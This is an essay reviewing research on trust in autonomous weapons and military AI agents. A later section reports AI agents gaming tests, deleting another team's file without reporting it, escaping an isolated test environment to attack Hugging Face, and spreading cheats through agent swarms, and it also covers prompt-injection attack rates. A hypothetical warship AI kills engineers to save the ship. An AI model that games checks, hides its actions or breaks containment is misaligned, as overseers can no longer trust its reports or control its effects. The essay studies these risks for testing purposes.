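Tate calls a system *assured* when the authorities responsible for it have enough justified confidence in its trustworthiness to allow its use in specified contexts. The confidence required depends on the risks and benefits. An army might accept weaker evidence for a drone that attacks empty vehicles in a desert than for one that attacks people in a town. Tate compares AI to early bridge-building, when it was often easier to build a bridge than to know how much weight it could bear.

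This confidence comes from an *assurance case*, a set of explicit arguments that the system is trustworthy enough for its intended use. Tests supply the evidence. For example, an army might claim that a drone will attack fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the civilian vehicles it meets in daylight in one stretch of desert. Its evidence might be 3,000 trials with civilian vehicles in a similar desert, in which the drone attacked none of them. It would then have to argue that the local vehicles look like those in the trials, that the enemy hasn't learned to disguise civilian cars as tanks, and that the drone still runs the same version of the software. Someone who disagrees can then challenge a particular step.

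Tate was optimistic that existing methods could produce assured autonomous systems, and thought some systems were being held back because their trustworthiness couldn't be measured. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, are less confident about AI agents, a newer kind of system that pursues a goal through many steps, chooses its own sources and tools, and may remember earlier sessions. They extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and found that the practices rest on eight assumptions, all of which are weaker for agents.

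One assumption behind testing in advance is that testers can sort situations into groups and test an example from each. Richard and colleagues imagine an agent that proposes moving a maintenance unit from one support area to another, and moving the unit protecting the main attack an hour before the attack begins. A tester might class both as reassignments and test only the harmless one.

Another assumption, that repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process, may not hold for agents. Each step an agent takes affects the next, so a small early difference can change the result. An agent with memory can also behave differently from week to week without an update. Agents also read material that nobody chose in advance, and an enemy could plant text in it that they treat as instructions.

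These conclusions come mainly from reasoning about how agents work rather than from trials of military agents, and classified programmes may already have solved some of the problems. The conclusions also don't apply to simpler machines like the Phalanx, since Richard's team excluded rule-based systems and ordinary machine learning.

Richard and colleagues think testers can still support narrower claims, such as that an agent stays within a defined mission or obeys limits that other software enforces while it runs. Such limits can reduce how much testers have to prove statistically. A drone with fuel for 10 kilometres can't attack a village 50 kilometres away, however badly its classifier performs, but the fuel limit doesn't protect a school within range.

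They also want evidence to expire, and some of it to come from use after the system enters service. An army could begin by requiring a person to approve every attack by an autonomous weapon, and record what the weapon would have done on its own. Several thousand recorded decisions from the place where the army meant to use the weapon would be better evidence than the same number from a test range. Investigators would have to establish afterwards what each object was, including those the weapon left alone, because an operator's approval doesn't show that a target was hostile.

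## Is reliability enough, or must soldiers understand why a weapon acts?

A good record is enough for soldiers to trust a weapon in the kinds of situation where it earned that record. In new kinds of situation, they also need some idea of why it acts as it does. Roff and Danks (2018), in *Trust but Verify*, argue that soldiers currently have no way to gain that understanding of a truly autonomous weapon. Giving a weapon more autonomy could therefore lead soldiers to trust it less.

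### Roff and Danks's argument

In *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, the slides for a talk, Heather Roff, who studies the ethics of war, and the philosopher David Danks start from the difference between trusting equipment and trusting people. Trusting equipment is what they call thin trust, which means knowing *what* something will do because it is predictable and reliable. This works only in familiar contexts. Thick trust, the kind people have in each other, means knowing *why* someone will act, and it carries over to situations that neither person has met before.

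A soldier might trust her radio because it has worked in every exercise. Her trust in a comrade depends on knowing his character. If their patrol finds a crowd blocking a bridge, a situation they have never practised, she can still guess what he will do because she knows he is patient and would rather be late than hurt a bystander. Roff and Danks call the first kind of trust thin and the second thick. They think soldiers need only thin trust in their equipment but thick trust in one another, since battlefields change quickly and training can't cover every situation.

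More autonomy in a weapon takes away the basis for thin trust without providing one for thick trust. Roff and Danks have in mind a narrower class of weapons than the Pentagon's directive covers. These weapons select and attack targets, but also respond to changes in context and make plans beyond the immediate goal. Roff and Danks thought they probably belonged to the near future. Such a weapon can do something new even in a familiar place, so a soldier can't be sure what it will do. It also has no human beliefs or desires, so her understanding of people may not help her work out why it acts, especially if it learns.

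The argument works only if a soldier has no other way to predict what a machine will do, but she can also predict it from knowing how it works. The soldier with the mine-clearing robot, for instance, could foresee that it would miss plastic mines without attributing any beliefs to it. Roff and Danks's slides describe the "why" of ordinary equipment as purely mechanistic, but a soldier can still use a mechanistic explanation to predict what the equipment will do.

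Danks seems to want something similar in the Increment interview *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?* Danks says that to know whether a system will do the right thing in a surprising situation, people need to understand what it prioritises, how it values the world and which actions it can take. The designers of a simple weapon could write most of that down. This is much harder for a neural network, because its priorities come partly from training and its designers may not know exactly what it has learned.

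A little evidence suggests that people who work on military training want to understand how an autonomous system makes decisions. *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2023) reports a survey of experts on what would lead them to trust or distrust an autonomous teammate. The most common answer was understanding its decision logic, but only three people gave it, and most respondents didn't use autonomous systems.

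### Does a limited mission make a weapon predictable?

Danks gives the example of a robot ordered to clear a room of hostile forces. The person who sends it in doesn't know how it will move through the room or what it will consider hostile. An unpredictable route is mostly harmless, and may even help by confusing the enemy, but the robot could kill a civilian if its judgement about who is hostile is unpredictable. A soldier therefore doesn't need to predict everything the robot does, as long as she can predict whom it will attack.

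Limiting where and for how long a weapon operates makes that easier. Spayne, Lacey and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?*, distinguish a system that works independently in a defined environment, such as a driverless car on a racetrack, from one that does so in an unrestricted environment. The people they interviewed also wanted to be able to raise or lower a system's autonomy as conditions changed.

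A time limit reduces the chance that a weapon will meet a situation unlike any in its tests. If that chance is 1% each hour, and the hours are independent, the chance of meeting at least one such situation in t hours is 1 − 0.99^t. This is 1% for a one-hour mission, 21% for a day and 82% for a week. A tighter boundary would also reduce the hourly chance. A weapon that hunts tanks for an hour over an empty stretch of desert could therefore deserve thin trust, even though it counts as autonomous under the directive.

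Roff and Danks could reply that a weapon like the Phalanx isn't autonomous in their sense. That is fair, but then their paradox doesn't apply to it or to many other weapons that choose their own targets.

Setting a boundary on a weapon's use makes surprises rarer but doesn't help the weapon handle them. Even within the boundary, an enemy soldier may try to surrender in the first minute. Danks points out that engineers are good at building systems that are reliable in particular contexts, but not necessarily ones that can tell which context they are in or notice when it changes. If a weapon could recognise an unfamiliar situation and hold its fire, soldiers would only need to predict that it would hold back in such situations. Testers could measure this ability by showing the weapon things deliberately left out of its training.

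The law also rules out the most unpredictable weapons. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, assumes that any weapon an army uses is predictable enough for soldiers to control its effects, since using a less predictable one would be impermissible. Wood still expects some unpredictability, because AI systems adapt to their surroundings while working with incomplete knowledge.

### Can soldiers trust a weapon as a handler trusts a dog?

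Wood's main reply to the demand for understanding is that trust has never required it. People trust one another without seeing into each other's minds, and soldiers have long worked with dogs, which are opaque and sometimes disobey. In Wood's view, a dog's handler relies on familiarity. After months of working with the dog, she can sense when it is likely to misbehave.

Wood supports this with research by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman on how ordinary people use words related to trust. The words fall into four groups, which describe someone as reliable, capable, sincere or ethical. Wood argues that an opaque weapon could earn trust in three of these respects. Tests could show that it was capable and reliable. If it always held back when a target was unclear or many civilians were nearby, people could reasonably call it ethical too, though Wood admits that the word is awkward for a machine.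 It is unclear, however, how a machine could be sincere.

A weapon can pass its trials for the wrong reason. Suppose all the civilian vehicles in the trials were parked near houses, and the weapon learned to spare any vehicle near a house. It would have a perfect trial record but would attack a lorry carrying food along an open road. A weapon that had learned to recognise civilian vehicles would have the same record, and more trials of the same kind would not distinguish the two. Testers would have to think of trying a lorry on an open road, or find out what the weapon was responding to.

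A dog can also learn the wrong cue, but people have lived with dogs for thousands of years and know a good deal about what distracts them. People know even more about each other. Bailey (2023), in *Why humans can't trust AI*, argues that humans can largely predict one another because they share the human experience, which AI does not. A soldier can't observe her comrade's thoughts, but she knows what it is like to be exhausted or afraid.

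Wood accepts part of this objection. Dogs make mistakes because of fear or frenzy, while an AI system's mistakes may come from a programming error, poor training data or enemy interference. A handler may well see that her dog is frightened, but she may see no sign that an AI system's training data was corrupted.

Familiarity can also increase trust without improving judgement. Wood observes that pet owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, and presents this as evidence that trust depends more on familiarity than on technical knowledge. But Wood adds in a footnote that owners are not always as good as the psychologist at predicting what their animals will do. If so, the comparison gives little reason to think that trust based on familiarity is deserved.

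An army could test handlers' instincts by asking them to predict a weapon's choices in situations new to both them and the weapon. It could then compare their predictions with those of engineers and of soldiers who had only read the test results. If the handlers did no better, their instincts would be a poor reason to launch the weapon.

Soldiers may also take risks because they are attached to a robot. Wood cites a report of a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover one, although sparing soldiers such risks is a main reason for using robots. Wood suggests that handlers could train with an AI program that the army loads into a replaceable machine just before a mission. If the enemy destroyed the machine, the handler would still have the program she trained with. But the same program might run many weapons at once, so an error that would be limited to one dog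 could be repeated across a whole fleet.

### What can a weapon's explanation show?

An explanation might show why a weapon acts even if a record can't. Researchers on *explainable AI* try to make systems whose behaviour people can follow, often by attaching an explanation to each decision. Wood cautions that a system with explanations may be just as opaque as one without them, and that an explanation helps only someone who already trusts it. Wood adds that a system that gives bad explanations may lose more trust than one that gives none.

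Many of these methods examine only a system's inputs and outputs. One covers up parts of an image and records which parts change the classifier's answer. Another looks for a simple rule that gives nearly the same answers as the classifier, such as "it attacks vehicles with tracks and a gun barrel". Even a rule that matched the classifier on 980 of 1,000 images could fail to describe any of its mistakes, because the classifier might have made 20 mistakes, on exactly the 20 images where the two disagreed. A soldier who read the rule would then become more confident in the classifier for no good reason.

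Language models can give reasons for their recommendations in ordinary sentences, which look more like the reasons a comrade would give. But the model generates those reasons as another output, and they may not describe the computation that produced the recommendation.

It may not make sense to ask whether a weapon's explanation is honest. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) ties honesty to trust, as distinct from mere reliance. On that account, an AI system that people treat purely as a tool can be neither honest nor dishonest. Soldiers can still ask whether the explanation is accurate, and testers can check. If the explanation is that the weapon identified its target by the gun barrel, testers can edit the barrel out of the picture and see whether the answer changes. They can do the same with houses if they suspect the weapon is responding to those.

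Explanations are more useful to testers with time to check them than to a soldier with seconds to decide. Wood thinks they could also help a handler who knows a system well predict what it will do, though they might give her a false sense of security and dull her instincts. A drone that attacks without a radio link can't send an explanation at the time, but its records might help investigators afterwards if they could recover them.

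### Trust and mere reliance

Some philosophers would object to the whole discussion, because they think a machine is not the kind of thing a person can trust. Their argument usually begins with a distinction that Annette Baier drew in 1986. The philosopher Immanuel Kant kept such regular habits that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, Baier wrote, they might have been disappointed, but he wouldn't have betrayed their trust. They had only relied on him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, most philosophers agree that trust is reliance plus some extra factor, but they disagree about what the factor is. (They use "reliance" more broadly than automation researchers do, to include a person's expectations as well as her actions.)

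Baier thought trust goes beyond reliance because people who trust someone count on that person to act out of goodwill towards them. They can feel betrayed if the goodwill is missing. Onora O'Neill objected that a patient may trust a doctor's professionalism without expecting goodwill. Katherine Hawley replaced goodwill with commitment, so trusting people means believing they have made a commitment and relying on them to keep it. A shelf makes no commitments, so its owner has no reason to feel betrayed if it collapses under a vase. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, Karen Jones held in 1996 that people can rely on machinery but can trust only agents. Jones allowed that an agent could be artificial, so even this view doesn't exclude every possible machine.

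Several writers have applied the distinction to AI. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) criticises a European Commission expert group for proposing that people should trust AI. It argues that AI fails two of the usual tests for trust because it has no emotions and can't be held responsible for what it does. AI passes a third test, the "rational" account, but the paper treats that as a form of reliance. *Keep Trusting* reports that Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the expert group, called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense". *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026), which draws on African philosophical traditions, takes a milder view. It argues that technical reliability is essential but not enough for genuine trust, and that AI in healthcare must also be morally responsive.

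One reply is that researchers on automation never claimed that machines have motives. Lee and See's definition mentions the person's goals but attributes no motives to the machine. A paper from RUSI, a British defence think tank, describes trust in AI as holding expectations about its behaviour "without reference to intentionality or morality". Some philosophers define trust between people similarly, as seeing little risk in relying on someone, whatever that person's motives. Critics rightly object that this erases the difference between trust and reliance, but that matters much less for a machine, which has no motives to leave out. The researchers' use of the word also fits ordinary speech, since people talk naturally about trusting Google Maps or not trusting a robot vacuum cleaner, as Viehoff (2023) observes.

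This dispute is largely about the word "trust". A philosopher could replace it with "reliance" throughout a study of soldiers and drones without changing any of the study's measurements.

The philosophers' distinction does help clarify Roff and Danks's argument, though. They call the deeper kind of trust interpersonal, but they want it because it lets soldiers predict one another in new situations, which takes knowledge rather than goodwill. A soldier may understand an enemy officer's values well enough to predict what he will do and still not trust him in Baier's sense. A machine with no goodwill could therefore provide much of what Roff and Danks say soldiers need, if people could find out what it prioritises.

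Even a reliable autonomous weapon couldn't answer for its mistakes the way a comrade who breaks a promise can, by explaining himself, apologising or facing punishment. Ryan fears that calling AI trustworthy will divert responsibility from the people who build and use it. Wood would hold the weapon's handler responsible for it, as a dog's handler is responsible for the dog.

In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, C. Thi Nguyen argues that people can trust objects in a sense that goes beyond relying on them. Nguyen describes a climber who trusts her rope by no longer asking whether it will hold. If it fails, she may well feel betrayed, as people do by their own memory or shaking hands, because the rope had become part of how she acts. By contrast, someone crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes relies on the ground but tests each step, and so does not trust it.

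Unquestioning trust sounds a lot like the attitude of operators who stopped checking automation they trusted. But a sensible climber inspects her rope before she starts, when she can still choose another, and stops thinking about it on the cliff, where worrying would only distract her. Soldiers could likewise ask all their questions about a weapon they can't recall before they launch it. A weapon that someone can still stop is different, because a supervisor who no longer questions it is unlikely to notice when to stop it.

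### Handlers, shared training and buying weapons differently

Roff and Danks propose three changes to help soldiers develop deeper trust, and they think armies may need all three. One is to assign each weapon a specialist handler, similar to a dog handler. The rest of the unit wouldn't have to understand the weapon, because they could trust the handler, who is a person and can give reasons.

In Wood's more detailed version of this idea, handlers would be present while engineers trained the AI, see its mistakes and try to trick or break it. In the field, they would decide whether to use it, and afterwards they would help technicians find out what had gone wrong. A handler who had tried sending a lorry down an open road would have discovered that the weapon was responding to houses. But she can find only the faults she thinks to look for, and a software update may make some of her knowledge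 out of date. She also cannot accompany a drone that flies off alone. Danks therefore stresses her decision before the mission, when she can still examine both the weapon and its surroundings and refuse to use it.

A second change is to train the whole unit with the weapon, in boot camp or on low-stakes missions, so that everyone sees what it does and learns to work around it. This would mostly build thin trust. By Roff and Danks's reasoning, training can't include every situation a unit will meet, so a good training record isn't enough for the situations left out. People who train together learn about each other's characters, which helps them later in places they never trained for, but a machine's habits may not carry over so well. Trainers could do better by designing exercises that distinguish between possible reasons for the weapon's behavior, for instance by moving the vehicles away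 from the houses.

The third proposal is to change how armies develop and buy these weapons, so that everyone involved understands them and what they are for. Many currently don't. Spayne's team interviewed 20 people from Britain's Ministry of Defence and industry, and most confused automated systems with autonomous ones, despite knowing systems such as the Phalanx in detail. Roff told the Carnegie Council, an American ethics institute, that an organisation with the best autonomous machine in the world could still fail to use it as its designers intended if it hadn't prepared its culture and trained its operators.

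Plummer (2025), a former US Army officer who works for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues in *Warfighters, Not Engineers, Decide What AI Can Be Trusted* that Congress should require an assessment of operators' trust before an AI system enters production or service. Operators would judge, for example, whether the system works with poor communications, whether it reduces the mental effort of their job and whether it fails gracefully or catastrophically.

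These are good questions, but they are all about how the system performs, not why it acts as it does. A bad system could also pass an assessment of trust because soldiers like it. Plummer's assessment would be more informative if operators also had to predict what the system would do in unfamiliar cases.

A British training card, *What does “trust” mean in relation to AI systems?*, attributes a different set of remedies to Roff and Danks: training for operators, transparent design and continuous evaluation. All three are sensible, but the card leaves out their proposals for a handler and for training with the whole unit.

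Peter Spayne, a weapon engineer in the Royal Navy, proposed another approach, combining psychology with engineering, in *What Does Trust Mean in the Context of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems?* (2023). Spayne first set out to develop a model for building trust among the people who would introduce autonomous weapons, but changed direction because the Navy's existing safety checks apply either to machines or to people, and an autonomous weapon needs elements of both.

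Spayne, Lacey and colleagues (2025), in *Operating itself safely*, use a handgun to explain the problem. Certificates for its design and maintenance show that the gun is safe to operate, and the soldier's training shows that he or she will operate it safely. If software inside the gun decides when to fire, the weapon does part of the soldier's job, and neither check was designed for that. Roff and Danks found the same gap between equipment and comrades. Spayne's team proposes to fill it with a new certificate stating that the weapon is "safe to operate itself safely".

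In the 2024 version of the scheme, a weapon would first receive interim approval for a particular environment. The Navy would monitor it in use, grant full approval after a long run of consistently safe performance, and withdraw that approval if necessary. Spayne and colleagues accept that nobody can fully guarantee how a system will respond to new situations, but they think repeated good performance may justify what they call reliability trust. This is a form of thin trust, with monitoring to detect when it no longer holds. They also concluded that it was not yet viable to buy systems meant to be autonomous as a rule rather than an exception.

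One of their own examples shows that a system's good record may not reveal how it will act in a new situation. An AI system running a warship detects a fire in a machinery space where engineers are working. It calculates that they probably can't put out the fire or escape before the flames reach a leaking fuel valve. It seals the compartment and removes the oxygen, which kills the engineers and saves the ship. A hundred well-handled fires in empty compartments would not have warned the crew of this. To predict it, they would have needed to know how the system weighed their lives against the ship.

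## What would it mean for a weapon to share goals, and whose goals count?

The warship's AI system saved the ship, as the crew would have wanted, but did so by killing the engineers. Whether it shared the crew's goals depends on what sharing a goal means. It can mean that a machine's behaviour helps someone get what she wants, that its programmed objective matches what she wants, or that it is committed to her goal as a good teammate would be. Defence writers use the phrase in all three ways, usually without saying which.

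### Behaviour, objective or commitment

Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy an enemy ammunition lorry in a field. The drone is programmed to attack the hottest engine it can find, which today is the lorry's. Its behaviour serves the commander's goal, but its objective doesn't match hers. If a farmer's tractor had the hottest engine, the drone would attack that instead. A drone programmed to attack lorries carrying ammunition would have a matching objective, but it might still miss if its camera were bad.

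Suppose the commander's own troops capture the lorry while the second drone is on its way. The drone would destroy the lorry anyway. A human teammate would hold back, because he would know that she wanted to keep ammunition from the enemy and that her troops could now use it.

If helpful behaviour is enough for a machine to share goals, then "shared goals" means only that the machine is reliable at the right task, which a good record can show. A matching objective gives people some reason to expect good behaviour where nobody has tested the machine. Commitment would help even when events have made the objective wrong.

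Lee and See define trust in terms of whether a system will help achieve a person's goals, which requires only that the system behave helpfully. Konaev and colleagues' definition, which mentions "defined goals", also requires only helpful behaviour. The same is true of a 2012 Defense Science Board report, which called for testers to prove that autonomous systems were safe and competent at their missions.

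Lyons, Clark and colleagues (2017), in *Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems*, quote that report, but their argument requires at least a matching objective. They discuss machines that respond to situations their designers didn't anticipate, where past behaviour is a poor guide. They also want people to act as the machine's partners rather than its overseers, and they think the machine may need to challenge a person whose decision would break ethical guidelines. Challenging someone on those grounds is close to commitment. Hou and colleagues' model also goes beyond a fixed objective, because it requires the machine to recognise what its partner is trying to achieve.

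In *Toward a Theory of Human-AI Co-Learning and Trustworthiness*, Diedrich, Riccio and colleagues (2023) ask the most of AI. They want it to be a trusted partner within mission command, the US Army's practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and leaving them to work out how. In their example, an AI system advises a reconnaissance team to move 500 metres north, where the terrain will hide the team's radio signals. It then suggests hiding places near a bridge and warns that the enemy may be using two of them.

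However, they propose to collect evidence only about behaviour. They deliberately set aside what goes on inside the "head" of a person or machine, and build on a method from basic training in which recruits rate one another on what they can see. A recruit's rating for duty, for instance, might range from being unprepared for tasks to completing them efficiently. This works for recruits because small acts reveal something about character. It is much less clear that an AI system's punctual reports during an exercise would show how it would treat a wounded soldier who was slowing the mission down.

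### A missile that reliably hits the wrong target

Wood's example of an anti-radiation missile shows how a machine can be reliable without serving its user's goal. According to *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, such a missile generally locks onto and destroys the strongest radio source in its cone-shaped search area. It usually cannot tell military sources from civilian ones. A pilot who fires it wants to destroy an enemy radar, so the missile's objective matches hers only where that radar is the strongest source.

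| | The enemy radar has the strongest signal | A civilian transmitter has the strongest signal |
|---|---|---|
| **Reliable missile** | Usually destroys the radar | Usually destroys the civilian transmitter |
| **Unreliable missile** | Often misses the radar | Often misses the civilian transmitter |

Suppose engineers improve the missile so that it hits its chosen source 95 times in 100 instead of 60. Firing 100 missiles will then destroy 35 more radars where the radar is the strongest source, but 35 more civilian transmitters where those are strongest, and people near the transmitters would have been safer with the worse missile. Tests on a range with a single transmitter can't distinguish these cases, because the missile does the same thing in both.

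Wood says the missile "predictably misbehaves" in the second case and blames negligent users rather than the weapon. The law supports putting some of the burden on users. An attack is indiscriminate if it isn't directed at a specific military objective, so firing the missile towards a town full of transmitters could be unlawful even if nothing malfunctioned.

Blaming users is reasonable when the weapon follows a rule that fits in one sentence, because a pilot who knows the rule can find out what is transmitting before she fires. Blaming her is less reasonable when the weapon relies on a neural network whose rule she cannot know.

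### Why a commander's intent is hard to program

Commanders usually explain the purpose of an order so that subordinates can adapt when the plan fails. Suppose a commander tells a unit to keep the enemy off a bridge for 24 hours so that her supply column can cross the next day. If a programmer told a machine only to maximise the hours without enemy soldiers on the bridge, it could get a perfect score by blowing up the bridge.

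The programmer could add a penalty for damage:

score = H − kD

Here H is the number of hours the enemy stays off the bridge, D is the fraction of the bridge destroyed, and k is how much the damage matters. Demolition scores 24 − k. If defending the bridge would hold it for 20 hours and destroy a tenth of it, defence scores 20 − 0.1k, which is higher if k is above about 4.4. Against a stronger enemy, defence might hold the bridge for only 10 hours, and k would have to be above about 15.6 for defence to score higher.

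With k = 10, the machine would therefore defend the bridge against a weak attack and demolish it in a strong one. That would ruin the commander's plan if the column still had to cross, but it might be what she wanted if the column had taken another road. She never mentioned k to the programmer, and she probably couldn't have given a number if asked.

Soldiers fill such gaps with judgement. The Army's Warrior Ethos, which Diedrich and colleagues use as a standard of trustworthy behaviour, includes promises to always place the mission first and never leave a fallen comrade. These promises can conflict, and soldiers then have to decide what to do. Diedrich's team describe a technically skilled platoon leader who accomplishes the mission but loses the soldiers' trust by needlessly pushing them to breaking point. A programmer has to decide in advance how a machine will handle such conflicts, or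 it will handle them in a way that nobody chose.

Language models make part of this easier. A current model can infer from the order about the bridge that the column needs something to drive across, without anyone choosing a value for k. But a model can understand an instruction and still not follow it.

### Showing users what a machine is trying to do

Lyons and colleagues propose that designers show people a machine's goals rather than expecting them to infer these from its behaviour. Their "intentional model" would describe the machine's purpose, how it ranks its goals, and how it will deal with people. A user might learn whether it always follows commands, interrupts a task when necessary, or accepts some inefficiency to reduce risk. The warship's crew could then have learned beforehand that the system ranked the ship above the engineers.

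Designers would make sure they could trace the machine's goal-directed behaviour back to its code. Testers would check whether it kept to its stated priorities in many settings, including morally difficult ones. Users would train with it on missions where its goals conflicted, and their instructors might ask them to explain why the result differed from the original intention. The bridge would make a good exercise, since a unit that watched the machine demolish the bridge in a simulator would learn something about k.

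The proposal depends on the stated goals actually driving the machine. Engineers can often check this in ordinary code, but neural networks are among the hardest systems for people to understand, as Lyons and colleagues acknowledge.

Communication can also raise trust without giving people any better reason for it. Lyons and colleagues describe an experiment in which a robot guided people through a virtual building, made navigation errors, and later offered to lead them out in an emergency. An explanation or apology straight after the errors had no effect on trust. But when the robot gave the same explanation or apology just before people chose whether to follow it, their trust was completely restored, although the robot was no better at navigating. In Jacovi and colleagues' terms, the restored trust was unwarranted, because the robot's trustworthiness hadn't caused it.

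### What tests of AI agents show about departing from a task

Developers often train AI models by rewarding them for success, and the models sometimes find ways to earn the reward without doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking. NIST, the US government's standards institute, explains that developers have to design training tasks carefully to prevent this. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, describes reward hacking in AI agents as "satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent".

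In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Google's older Gemini 3.8 Flash.

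In one scenario, someone asked an agent to free up space in a store of software files shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. The person who asked got the free space, but the deletion harmed the other team.

The consequences have already affected outsiders. According to Faisal, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test in July escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the program that scored them.

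The same month, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that five leading models had all tried to cheat in its cybersecurity tests. When testers asked about it afterwards, the models called their behaviour wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. AISI says that by "cheating" it does not necessarily mean an intent to deceive. Some models may have misunderstood the rules. That would worry an army less, because clearer orders could fix a misunderstanding but might do little about a model that understood its orders and ignored them.

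Agents also copy one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Among those who then saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. If armed drones shared solutions this way, a shortcut one drone found could spread before anyone noticed.

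Like hallucination rates, these cheating rates can't be used as a weapon's error rate. An anti-radiation missile, for instance, follows its rule and has no scoring system to cheat. Even if a weapon contained an AI agent, its cheating rate would depend on which shortcuts were available in its task.

An average can also hide a serious weakness. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% is a mean over 25 scenarios, so it could result from cheating in a fifth of the runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. For an army whose mission resembled that scenario, the relevant rate would be 20%. The estimates are also uncertain, and the range Faisal reports for Claude Opus 5.5, 1.2% to 7.8%, is far too wide to support a claim about one failure in 1,000.

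Gray Swan's test of reward hacking doesn't include an enemy either, and an agent that sticks to its user's goal when left alone may still be easy for an enemy to redirect. A separate test measures whether attackers can take over an agent by hiding instructions in material it reads, and models rank quite differently on it. Eastmoney's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), a Chinese report on the results, gives Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon the lowest rates of successful attack, at 2.3% and 2.5%, although they cheated more than OpenAI's best. The rate for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was 94.3%.

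The results provide some evidence about agents' general tendencies. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the view that such cheating is a warning about settings where more is at stake. Anthropic's research in August partly supports this, because models that learned to cheat in training later misbehaved more seriously. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* also reports that cheating carries over to other tasks. These findings are a reason to test military agents for cheating, though they don't show how often those agents will cheat.

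Military testers could adapt a method from Efroni. Because people and AI judges can both fail to notice cheating, the researchers planted loopholes in the tasks so that a computer could detect when an agent used one. Testers could build a simulator in which a weapon could get credit for a hit without identifying its target, and count how often it got credit that way.

### Whose goals count?

The agent that deleted another team's file helped the person who instructed it, but not the other team. Weapons raise the same problem in a much worse form, because some of the people they affect never chose to use them.

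An armed drone might protect a supply convoy passing through a town. Its operator wants to get the drivers home alive. The commander wants the supplies to arrive by noon, even at some risk to the drivers. The government that sent the convoy wants the townspeople to stop supporting the insurgents. A shopkeeper on the route wants to drive to work without being killed. If the drone fires at any car that comes within 200 metres, it may serve the operator's and commander's goals well but defeat the government's and kill the shopkeeper.

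The definition refers to "the people who depend on" the system. If that means people who chose to use it, it covers the operator, the commander and perhaps the government. If it includes anyone who will suffer when the machine makes a mistake, the shopkeeper depends on the drone more than any of them. Automation researchers define trust as requiring the trusting person to be vulnerable, and she is. But their definition also requires the machine to help achieve her goals, so she has no reason to trust it unless someone made her safety part of its objective.

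The law of war forbids armies to direct attacks at civilians, whatever the operator or commander wants. But it tolerates some unintended harm to them, so a drone could obey the law and still give a civilian's safety less weight than she would. In *Robots and respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow concludes that using autonomous weapons against insurgents or infantry in cities is unlikely to be ethical for the foreseeable future. He accepts that such weapons aren't inherently unable to tell targets from civilians, and that limited uses against particular kinds of target might be acceptable.

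### Could local people trust an army of robots?

In 2011 the philosopher Thomas Simpson argued that an army made up mainly of autonomous robots could not win a war against insurgents who hide among civilians. Winning such a war requires the trust of the local population, which Simpson thought robots could not earn.

Simpson meant more by trust than predicting what the robots would do. Villagers need to believe that soldiers will take them into account, and the most important basis for that belief is good character, a stable tendency to value the right things and act sensibly on them. A robot that only follows rules will sometimes do something perverse that a decent person would have avoided. If engineers ever built robots with real motives, people would start to care about them and hold them responsible. Sending those robots to die would then be no better than sending soldiers, and the moral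 reason for using robots would disappear.

Simpson also thought using robots would send the wrong signal. A government that risks only machines can leave whenever it likes, so villagers who helped it against the insurgents might reasonably fear it would abandon them.

A critic replied in 2019 that villagers rarely have good evidence of a soldier's character. Soldiers act under orders and face punishment for misconduct, so a villager can't tell whether a polite soldier is kind or merely disciplined. Foreign soldiers may also have different values from hers. Even a soldier of good character might not do what she wants. If she expects the troops to shoot insurgents on sight, a conscientious soldier may hesitate and try to capture them.

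The critic suggested that people more often trust someone to perform a role. A car owner trusts her regular mechanic to fix her car because he is competent and has taken on the job. She doesn't need to know whether he is a good man. Villagers might trust a patrol robot in a similar way. As for the signal, the villagers might think a robot force would stay longer, since a government that loses no soldiers faces less pressure at home to withdraw.

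The critic is right that character is hard to observe, and this weakens Simpson's claim that robots face a special problem. But the comparison with a mechanic leaves out his incentive to do good work. He wants his customer to come back, and she can go elsewhere if he does a bad job. A villager can't choose a different patrol, and the robot loses nothing by doing badly. The villager would have to trust the army that set the robot's rules, and the critic does say that the whole force's reputation may matter more than individual soldiers' conduct.

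The critic also argued that robots might win trust just by seeming to have the right qualities, since people have become attached to robot vacuum cleaners and confided in simple chatbots. This may be true, but such trust would help the army more than the villagers, who would be trusting a machine for reasons unrelated to how it would treat them.

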